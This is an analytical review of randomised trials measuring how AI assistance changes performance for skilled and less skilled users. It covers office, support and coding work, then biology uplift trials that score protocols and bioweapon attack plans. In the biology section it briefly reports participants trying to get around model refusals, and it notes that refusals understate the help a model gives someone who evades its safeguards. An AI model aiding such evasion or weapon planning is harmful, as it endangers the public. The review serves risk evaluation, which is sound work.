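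Some of the consultants worked on 18 linked tasks within the AI's capabilities, about inventing and launching a new shoe. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. All the consultants had first done a similar task without AI. Compared with their scores on that task, those in the lower half improved by about 43% and those in the upper half by about 17%.

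These percentages compare consultants with their own earlier scores, so regression to the mean probably raised the lower half's gain and reduced the upper half's. Percentages also favour people who start low, but the lower half probably gained more points too. For the upper half to have gained more points, its starting scores would have to be over two and a half times as high, which is unlikely among consultants at one firm. A ceiling on the scores can't explain the whole difference, because the upper half also improved. A ceiling may matter more for the number of tasks completed, since nobody could complete more than 18.

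The remaining consultants got one task, which the researchers chose to be outside the frontier. They had to advise a company's chief executive using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The right answer depended on details in the notes, although the numbers in the spreadsheet looked complete. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI.

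Adopting a model's answers could narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers whether the answers are right or wrong. Right answers help the weakest workers most, because they have the most room to improve, while wrong answers mainly harm the advice of people who would otherwise have been right.

### Later studies

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger randomised trial in customer support, which the e-commerce company Alibaba ran for four weeks in early 2024. It covered 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job, and 2.56 million chats about issues such as refunds and deliveries. Alibaba gave about half of the agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. On average, agents with access identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster and got slightly better ratings, but customers came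 back with the same problem just as often.

The researchers sorted the agents into fifths by their customer ratings from the four weeks before the trial. Their estimates of the effect of access were:

| Earlier ratings | Length of chat | Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | Customers returning within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 5.9% shorter | +0.81 | No clear change |
| Second fifth | No clear change | +0.19 | No clear change |
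| Middle fifth | 2.3% shorter | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Fourth fifth | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | No clear change | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

The gap between the best and weakest agents narrowed again, but partly because the best agents got worse. They used the assistant least, in about 18% of chats compared with 39% for the lowest fifth, so blind trust in it probably doesn't explain their decline. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted their routine of handling several chats at once. When top agents used it, they spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly in the later stages of each chat.

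The changes in ratings look implausibly large. The lowest fifth's gain is about 19 times the average effect of 0.042. For an agent in that group who used the assistant in every chat, the estimated gain is 2.1 points on a five-point scale, even though the tool only helps to open the conversation. Regression to the mean is an obvious possible cause, because the researchers sorted agents by the same ratings whose change they then measured. Comparing agents with and without access within each fifth would remove this effect. But the main regression the researchers describe uses one set of day-to-day changes for all agents, and if the analysis by fifths does the same, its results will still include some regression to the mean. The figures for chat length and returning customers are more reliable, since neither was used to sort the agents. They still show weaker agents getting faster and the best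 agents solving slightly fewer problems.

A trial in Argentina extends the evidence to a newer model and a wider range of people. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* recruited 1,174 adults from survey panels in late 2025 and gave half of them an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants had to read several pieces of information about a business problem and write a reply to their boss that diagnosed it and proposed a solution. The trial used education as the baseline, dividing participants by whether they had completed at least half of a degree or other course after secondary school.

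Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.14, about three-quarters smaller. Both groups improved, but the gap narrowed because the less educated gained more (1.24 standard deviations, against 0.83 for the more educated). Scores with AI were still spread out, so a ceiling on scores probably doesn't explain the narrower gap. In the chat logs, the more educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

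Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. The less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations. But among people who had used it, the more educated were again ahead, by 0.20 standard deviations. People who used the assistant heavily could produce a good reply with little effort, but good answers afterwards came mainly from heavy users who had also worked at the task. As with the support agents during outages, users who had engaged with the help kept some of its benefit. However, the questions came only minutes later and concerned a problem they had just seen, so this is weak evidence of lasting skill.

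The same paper summarises three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. A coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers.

Not every recent trial found that less skilled people gain more from AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with either an AI model or traditional materials. AI raised performance on average, and the people who gained were those skilled at getting useful answers out of a model, filtering them and checking them. People who were poor at this gained little or even did worse. Neither university grades nor prior knowledge of the subject, which is how most studies sort people, predicted who gained.

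Pooling the literature doesn't resolve this yet. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) combined early studies and estimated an average gain of 17% across users of all kinds. They also found some evidence that gains are larger in experiments than in ordinary use, so the trials above may slightly overstate the gains.

The theoretical paper *Automation Experiments and Inequality* helps explain why results differ. In its model, workers have different skills at different tasks, and they either do each task themselves or delegate it to the machine. The effect on inequality depends partly on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

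Whether AI narrows the gap between workers depends on which part of the job it takes over and who was weak at that part. In a hypothetical job with two parts, research and writing, a model writes at level 6. Amir scores 3 on both parts and Beth scores 8 on both. Amir delegates the writing and his total rises from 6 to 9, while Beth keeps writing for herself and stays at 16, so the gap between them falls from 10 to 7. The same model widens the gap between Carla, who scores 9 on research and 4 on writing, and Dan, who scores 3 on research and 7 on writing. Carla delegates the writing and rises from 13 to 15, while Dan already writes better than the model and stays at 10, so the gap grows from 3 to 5.

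On balance, the finding that less skilled workers gain more from AI has held up well for short, self-contained office tasks, including with a model from 2025. It has not held everywhere, and it doesn't show who ends up better off, since a junior worker can gain more on each task and still lose the job. Lichtinger notes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that companies that adopt generative AI go on to employ fewer junior staff relative to other companies, while the number of senior staff barely changes.

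### From office workers to attackers

These results do not show that AI helps untrained attackers most, because even the weakest people in the workplace studies had some relevant background. The slowest support agent had been hired for the job, knew something about the product and got weekly feedback from a manager. Noy and Zhang's participants had about ten years' experience in their occupations. In the vocabulary of capability thresholds, most of these people were technical users or experts, so the studies compare more and less skilled people within those groups. The pattern may not hold for someone who has never done the work. The Argentine trial included people with less expertise, but its designers deliberately chose a problem that needed no specialist knowledge.

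The tasks were also short, and someone else had already defined the problem. The writing tasks took under half an hour, and a chat at the software company took about 40 minutes. Noy and Zhang note that their tasks fitted into a short prompt and did not require precise facts, which suited ChatGPT unusually well.

AI can narrow the gap between novices and experts on each step of a long project but widen it over the whole project. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed on the first try. AI raises a novice's chance on each step from 60% to 80%, and an expert's from 90% to 95%. On each step, the novice gains four times as many percentage points as the expert. Over all ten, the novice's chance of success rises from 0.6% to 11% and the expert's from 35% to 60%, so the expert gains more than twice as many points, though the novice's chance still grows by a much larger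 ratio. Real projects allow some retries, and their steps are not independent, but a study of one step can't show who would gain more from help with all of them.

Mistakes also did little harm in these studies. In the Alibaba trial, 38% of customers came back about the same problem within three days, and an agent tried again. Nobody checked the facts in the press releases. When errors do little harm, it is reasonable to accept a model's suggestions without being able to judge them, and weaker workers benefit from doing so. The same approach did harm in the BCG task outside the frontier, where the model's suggestion was wrong and only one answer counted.

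The explanation from customer support may not carry over either. That tool had a huge record of good agents doing the same job, with each chat labelled by its outcome. Work that is rare, secret or done by hand leaves no such record. The lack of a record is less reassuring than it would have been in 2021, because general models now help with many tasks for which nobody prepared special training data, and the Argentine trial found that one of these models greatly narrowed the performance gap between participants.

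Finally, the employers or researchers chose everyone's tasks and made sure that the AI group had the tool. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, argues that AI tends to narrow gaps between people under these conditions, but can widen them when people choose their own problems. An attacker has to choose the problem, decide what to ask and recognise a bad answer, without a manager's help.

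## Where more skilled users gain more: judging advice and choosing what to ask

Skill complementarity, in which more skilled users gain more, depends on what the user has to do before and after the AI answers.

Two bakers with falling sales might ask the same chatbot for help. The first asks how to get more customers. The second has noticed that her regulars come after ten, when the shelves are empty, and asks how to fit a second bake into a morning with one oven. She has chosen a better problem and described it more precisely. When the chatbot proposes a timetable, she sees that it leaves too little time for the dough to rise and asks for another, which she then has to carry out herself.

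Users need knowledge of the trade to choose the problem, ask precisely, spot wrong answers and carry out good advice, and failing at one can waste the others. Workers needed little of this knowledge in the office studies where weaker workers gained most, because someone else had chosen the problem and the AI's answer was usually good enough to send.

### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested an AI adviser on 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and computer shops. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. About half got an assistant built on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. It usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The control group got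 a standard business guide, partly so that both groups would feel they had received help and be equally inclined to report good results.

Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profit in four surveys. On average, the adviser made no clear difference (0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial did worse with it, by 0.09 standard deviations (−0.15 to −0.03), while those above the median did better by 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38). The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports these effects as a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker businesses and a possible gain of over 15% for the stronger ones. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the interval for the gain includes zero.

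Otis and colleagues had planned to test the difference between the two effects. It was 0.27 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.48, and it remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests they ran. Regression to the mean can't explain it, because each half had its own control group. The result also doesn't depend on whether the effects are compared as differences or ratios, since one group seems to have gained and the other lost. The pattern was weakest on a log-like scale, which the researchers consider unsuitable because it distorts revenues and profits near zero.

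The chat logs suggest that the two groups did not diverge in what they asked. Weaker performers sent 18.6 messages on average and stronger ones 15.5, but their questions were about the same length and covered much the same topics. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the text of an owner's messages whether the business was strong or weak. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group, and it did no better with the AI's answers. The interval around the 49% runs from 42% to 58%, so the questions may still have differed slightly.

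Weaker and stronger performers used the advice differently. The average owner received about 24 suggestions and could act on only a few. In the surveys, 39% of weaker performers in the control group mentioned advertising or cutting prices, and access to the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger performers with the adviser described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé or finding another source of power during blackouts. They were also about 11 percentage points more likely than similar owners in the control group to mention the AI, unprompted, when describing their changes.

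Otis and colleagues conclude that strong performers were better at picking out the useful suggestions. That is plausible, but it is less well supported than the finding that the effects differed. They did not show that the discounts caused the losses, and stronger businesses may simply have had more money to carry out good ideas. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues instead attributed the losses to weaker performers asking for help with harder problems, but they later dropped that explanation.

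### Debating with ChatGPT

The owners in Kenya had weeks to act on the advice, but the debaters in *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) had to use it within the hour, while an opponent argued back. Roldán-Monés recruited 142 students at two Spanish universities for one-on-one debates about economic policy in spring 2023. Everyone debated once without AI. Then a random half got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and could use it to prepare for the later rounds, while the others had the ordinary internet. Three judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored each recorded debate out of 50.

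On average, students with ChatGPT scored 2.2% higher, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 11.8% among students with a merit scholarship and 1.5% among the rest. Roldán-Monés tested this difference and found it significant, but only about 21 of the 142 students held scholarships, and significant differences found in groups that small tend to be exaggerated. A scholarship also measures academic success, not debating skill. First-round scores are closer to baseline expertise, and they show the same pattern, with the better half gaining and the weaker half not. The size of the better half's gain is unclear because the paper gives it as 0.47 standard deviations in one place and 0.8 in another.

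The judges' marks on each criterion suggest how the stronger students used the help. Students with scholarships improved on four of the five criteria, including the credibility of their evidence and how well they refuted the other side. The other students showed clear improvement only in how plainly they stated their position. A student can read out a chatbot's structure almost unchanged, but can't use a prepared text to answer an objection the opponent has just made. In Noy and Zhang's trial, where writers could submit ChatGPT's work as their own, the gap between stronger and weaker writers narrowed.

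Roldán-Monés thinks the stronger students were also better at getting information out of ChatGPT, but he infers this from their scores, not from what they typed. The Kenyan logs are a reason for caution, because strong and weak users there asked similar questions but got different results.

### Software, the contested case

The three field experiments in which a coding assistant raised developers' output by 26% point towards skill levelling. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023, giving randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as a person typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the data in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*.

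Cui and colleagues measured output by the number of pull requests, which are packages of code that developers submit for review. The interval around the 26% estimate runs from about 6% to 46%, and the estimate applies to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Only the Microsoft data included seniority. In that data, 82% of newer staff took up Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff. Newer and more junior developers also seemed to gain more from using it, though Cui and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

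*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI made much more experienced people less productive. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, and the researchers decided at random for each task whether the developer could use AI. Fixing the tasks beforehand avoids a weakness of counting pull requests, which can rise because people split the same work into smaller pieces.

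Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown seemed larger on the kinds of task that developers knew best. The same people did both familiar and unfamiliar work, so this comparison comes closer than most to separating the effect of expertise from other differences between people. The evidence is still weak, because Becker and colleagues collected familiarity ratings for only the later half of the tasks and warn that their sample is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

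These developers were good at spotting wrong answers, but the AI still wasn't worth using. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also relied on unwritten knowledge of their projects, such as which odd-looking line of code had to stay because it handled an unusual case.

Checking takes time, and an expert has less time to save. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. Prompting the AI and checking its answer takes c minutes and gives a usable result with probability q. If the result isn't usable, the developer does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is

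c + (1 − q)T

which is shorter than T only if c is less than qT. With q at 0.4, an expert who needs 30 minutes by hand saves time only if prompting and checking take less than 12 minutes. Someone new to the code who needs two hours can spend up to 48. If q rises to 0.9, the expert's limit rises to 27 minutes, so a more reliable model can turn an expert's loss into a gain even if checking gets no faster.

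Something like that may have happened within a year. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, more developers were using agents, which can carry out a coding task largely on their own. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

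Both intervals include zero. But if the two trials' estimates are independent, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The gap between the returning developers and the new recruits is about one standard error, which is too small to show that either group gained more.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to report the time spent on any one task.

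The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the tasks and people missing from the second trial and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that its author deliberately chose to push the estimate upward.

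Developers' own estimates are higher still. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The direction fits the trials, but participants in the first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

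These studies don't establish who gains more from AI in software. METR's trials included no beginners, and the Microsoft result concerns a tool that only completed lines of code. METR's second trial suggests that when experts gain nothing from AI, the cause may be the limits of that year's models, in which case the result will not last.

### Practice with AI and skill at using it

Some of the gains that trials credit to expertise could come from practice with AI, as in the invented case of Ruth, but the evidence that practice alone helps is thin. In METR's first trial, developers who had already used Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the study, did no better with AI than those who had not, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. One developer with more than 50 hours was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower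 with AI, reported over 100 hours of earlier practice, and including both brings the estimate for experienced users to about zero. In Kenya, 36% of the owners had been using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, and Otis and colleagues found no sign that the adviser affected them differently. Both studies could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Hours of use may also be a poor measure of skill. In Anand and Idan's trial, skill at questioning a model and checking its answers predicted who gained, but prior knowledge did not. The trial is the clearest case so far of baseline expertise predicting little.

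Some of this skill doesn't depend on knowing the subject. Quentin Anthony, one of the developers in METR's first trial, recommends starting new chats often, choosing different models for different jobs and setting firm limits on how long to use them, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). A novice could learn these habits quickly. Checking an answer depends more on knowing the field, because a user who has never seen a right answer has little to compare the AI's answer with.

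### What decides which pattern appears

Much of the disagreement between studies could come from differences in how often the AI is right, whether users notice when it is wrong, and whether success also requires something the AI can't do. A simple calculation shows how these factors interact.

Suppose a user asks the AI first, and it gives the right answer with probability q. If the answer is wrong, the user notices with probability d and does the work alone, succeeding with probability s. With or without AI, a last step remains that only the user can do, and it succeeds with probability r. Then

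chance of success without AI = r × s

chance of success with AI = r × [q + (1 − q) × d × s]

In the table, the less skilled user working alone gets the right answer 40% of the time, and the more skilled user 60%. The less skilled user notices 10% of the AI's errors and the more skilled user 90%, except in the third row. The last step always succeeds, except in the fourth row.

| Situation | Less skilled user | More skilled user | Larger gain in points |
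|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right 95% of the time | 40% → 95% | 60% → 98% | Less skilled |
| AI is right 30% of the time | 40% → 33% | 60% → 68% | More skilled |
| AI is right 30% of the time, but both users notice 90% of its errors | 40% → 55% | 60% → 68% | Less skilled |
| AI is right 95% of the time, but the last step succeeds for 30% of less skilled and 90% of more skilled users | 12% → 29% | 54% → 88% | More skilled |

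Routine customer support and short writing tasks resemble the first row, because the AI's answer is usually good enough to use.

The Kenyan trial resembles the second. Much of the advice was probably wrong for a given business, and owners who could not tell which parts were wrong did worse than if they had relied on their own judgement. The AI was also unreliable on the BCG task beyond its ability, but even highly trained consultants often failed to notice the error, so general skill does not guarantee a high d on a particular problem.

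The AI is as unreliable in the third row as in the second, but the less skilled user now gains more, only because errors are easy to see. In some programming, for example, a beginner can run a short program and find out at once whether it works, without understanding why. But on a large, old project, a change can pass every test and still break something that only a long-standing contributor would think of, so this work is closer to the second row.

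Debating resembles the fourth row, since the student still has to stand up and argue. Here the more skilled user gains twice as many percentage points, but the less skilled user's chance of success grows by a larger ratio (2.4 compared with 1.6), so which of them gains more again depends on the measure.

The calculation leaves out the time spent on checking, which was considerable for METR's developers. It also assumes that problems the AI gets wrong are no harder than usual for the user. In practice they often will be harder, which would reduce the benefit that both experts and novices get from noticing an error.

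Better models should move many tasks from the second row towards the first, so complementarity that comes from bad advice may fade. The fourth row would change much less. Even if the AI in that row were always right, the less skilled user's chance of success would rise only from 29% to 30%. It could rise further only if the AI also helped with the last step or took it over.

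## Biology tasks on paper: questions, protocols and attack plans

Most biology uplift trials involve no laboratory work. Participants answer exam questions, write a protocol (step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure) or draft an attack plan, and specialists mark what they wrote. These trials don't test how well people carry out the work, where more skilled users keep an advantage even if the AI's advice is perfect. They therefore tend to overstate how well less skilled users would do in a real project.

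### Experts and students with GPT-4

To compare skill levels, researchers need at least two kinds of user doing the same task with the same model, and a control group for each. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial that came close to this design, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone did five research tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, which covered different stages of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers from 1 to 10.

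With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among the experts and 0.41 points higher among the students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran, though the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only test.

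The experts seem to have gained over three times as much accuracy as the students, but OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and they spent some of their time trying to get around the safeguards. The research version also wrote longer lists, which probably raised the experts' completeness scores. With the same version, the students might have gained as much as the experts.

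Chance could also explain the gap. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points was twice its standard error, and the students' gain had a similar standard error, the 0.63-point difference between the gains would be about equal to its own standard error, which is far from significant. OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from the comparison, partly because its students were older and better educated than it had intended.

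In RAND's 2024 red-team study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people plan biological attacks in teams. (A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses.) Some teams had one of two AI models, and others had only the internet. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than those of the internet-only teams, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The teams mixed people of different backgrounds, so we can't tell from their scores whose work the AI improved.

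OpenAI suggests it may have found a small gain, when RAND did not, because it used an unrestricted model, a larger sample, and shorter tasks that participants did individually. But both results are compatible with no gain or a modest one, so they hardly conflict. Both studies used models from 2023, so we can't infer from them how much AI helps now.

### Novices with the models of 2025

By 2025, novices were gaining much more. In the trial that scored plans to acquire a biological weapon, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged two and a half times the control group's score, and Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. A plan can earn most of the marks and still fail because one step is missing. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

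Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks and let them compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The overall odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) combines two groups. Ten participants, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, each answered dozens of written questions, alternating between AI and no AI. Another 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. They did long coding and design tasks, typically one each, either with AI or without.

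Each of the ten participants worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between them do not distort the comparison. But ten people are too few to represent everyone without scientific training, or to show which of them AI helped most.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, these novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while the experts scored 31%. In molecular biology, the experts scored 33% and the novices with AI scored 25%. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

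The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The extra time did little for novices without AI, who still scored 5% in virology. A longer limit might have helped the experts much more, since they understood the questions.

The scoring also magnifies differences in accuracy. Each of these questions lists several statements, and an answer counts only if the person marks every one correctly. Suppose a question has eight statements, and a person's chance of judging each one correctly is independent of the others. Someone who judges 70% of statements correctly would get the whole question right about 6% of the time (0.7⁸), and someone who judges 85% correctly would get it right 27% of the time. An expert who judges 83% correctly would score 23%.

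These invented figures are close to the measured virology scores. The novices' fivefold increase could therefore reflect a moderate improvement on each statement, and their lead over the experts could reflect a very small advantage on each. Novices with AI also did better on a measure that gave partial credit, so the gain is not an artefact of the scoring.

A more basic limit is that no experts used AI in the study, so it cannot show whether novices gain more than experts. An expert who copied a model's answers would have scored as well as the model, and one who also corrected some of its errors would have scored higher. The results show that a novice with AI can match an expert without it, but now that anyone can use a chatbot, it matters more how novices and experts compare when both have AI.

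The 47 people with technical backgrounds had mixed results. On one coding task, the average score was 78% with AI and 17% without it. On another, both groups scored zero, so the task was too hard to show whether AI helped. On a long virology design exercise, participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key research paper, and they suspect that this left little for AI to find. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding and explaining information, and trials that give participants the main source will measure less of that benefit.

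### When the model does better alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave the tasks to models working alone, and on most of the tests the best model beat the novices who had AI. It scored 49% in molecular biology, where the novices scored 25%, and 61% on LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, where they scored 42%.

They had no easy way to know which answers to copy. Suppose a user consults three models, one that is right half the time and two that are each right a third of the time, and can't tell which is best. Picking one model's answer at random for each question gives an average score of 39%, below the best model's 50%, even if the user never overrules a model. About half of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

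Users can also reject a right answer. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, but a novice's check is often less reliable than the answer itself. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But the consultants at BCG did worse with AI on the task beyond its ability, so deferring makes sense only when the model is right more often than the user would be.

One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. But the comparison used only 18 questions, and a few participants found the questions posted in full online, so leaked answers may have raised the novices' scores.

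On the virology design exercise, the novices outscored the average model partly because two of the four models refused most of the requests, and each refusal scored zero. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that co-developed the virology troubleshooting test, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse 35% to 90% of the questions on the human pathogen and molecular biology tests, but score highly on those they answer. Counting refusals as wrong answers can therefore understate a model's capability and the help it could give a user who gets past its safeguards.

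In 2026, models working alone have moved much further ahead of unaided experts. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on the virology troubleshooting test and the later Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while human experts average 22%. On questions like these, a novice who copies the model's answer can now outscore most specialists working without AI. This levelling of skill is only weak evidence about longer work, where the user has to decide what to ask and combine many answers.

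### Biologists writing protocols

Anthropic's trials of longer tasks have mostly used people with PhDs. In its virology protocol trial, biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published procedure. Anthropic marked each protocol out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

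The ten biologists who used Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures. In a later trial, ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 and twelve who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Even the best protocol had two critical failures. With groups this small, chance could explain why Opus 4.6 seems worse than Opus 4.5. The conditions also differed, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three days.

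The biologists with Mythos Preview scored significantly higher than the six in the control group, with 64% of the marks compared with 37%. Nobody wrote a protocol with no critical failures, so that stricter measure could not detect any gain.

The biologists were still far from a sound protocol. They averaged 4.3 failures on 18 critical points, so they got about 76% of the points right. As a rough estimate, if each point independently had that chance of being right, about 0.7% of protocols would have all 18 right. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be a notable result. At an average of 1.8, the same calculation gives about 15% of protocols with no failures. The true shares could be higher, because someone who misunderstands one step will often get related steps wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer protocols. Even a protocol with no failures would still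 have to be carried out in a lab.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, as an agent. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols by biologists who used the model. Five runs are too few to show that the agent was better, and it had extra tools. Still, training in biology did not visibly improve the average protocol, which extends the finding about novices to people with PhDs. The biologists may have lacked the specialist knowledge needed to spot the model's mistakes.

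### Attack scenarios and expert red-teaming

In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. When a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes developed it in detail without questioning the premise. The trial had no control group, so it doesn't measure uplift.

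Specialists in virology, biosecurity and related fields did produce largely feasible scenarios with the model's help, and Anthropic takes the contrast as support for seeing the model as "a powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities". That reading is reasonable, but the contrast is not evidence that experts gain more, because, as Anthropic notes, experts can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without the model. Those who would have produced a feasible plan alone may have gained little except time.

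For this reason, Anthropic pays more attention to the experts' ratings of how much the model helped, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it gives insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview. Their median rating was 2, two biology experts gave 3, and nobody gave 4. If a third of the experts gave a model a 4, Anthropic would treat that as a sign that the model might have reached CB-2, the company's upper threshold.

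Biology experts also gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, but the three chemistry experts disagreed widely. According to Anthropic, two rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. These ratings are also impressions from people who had no matched attempt without AI to compare with, and METR's first trial showed that such impressions can be badly wrong.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic repeated the scenario trial with five teams. Each had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and someone highly skilled at using AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but even with a skilled AI user on each team, every plan had critical gaps. The trial had no teams without a skilled AI user for comparison.

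### Specialists and generalists with the same model

Giving the same model to specialists and to other biologists is a better test of whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. Anthropic has done this with a defensive task. Two-person teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. In the teams using Mythos 5, three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the specialists were among the world's leading experts on the disease in question.

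Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic writes that this suggests Mythos 5 "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge", and calls the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capabilities. But if specialists and generalists were equally good with AI, chance alone would put two generalist teams in the top two places one time in five. The result makes a large specialist advantage unlikely but is compatible with a moderate one.

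The study also doesn't show that generalists gained more from AI. No team worked without it, so we don't know how far apart specialists and generalists would have been otherwise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but they based this on the finished plans and didn't time anyone doing the work.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists did slightly better. Graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise, but that specialists keep a modest edge because they notice small technical problems. For example, specialists spotted a trade-off in the design that the model had not mentioned. The two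 exercises included only eleven teams, and generalists did better in the first, so the size of any remaining edge is very uncertain.

Specialists may also have had an advantage in the newest exercise of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. The exercise had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, though no report on any model so far, including theirs, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

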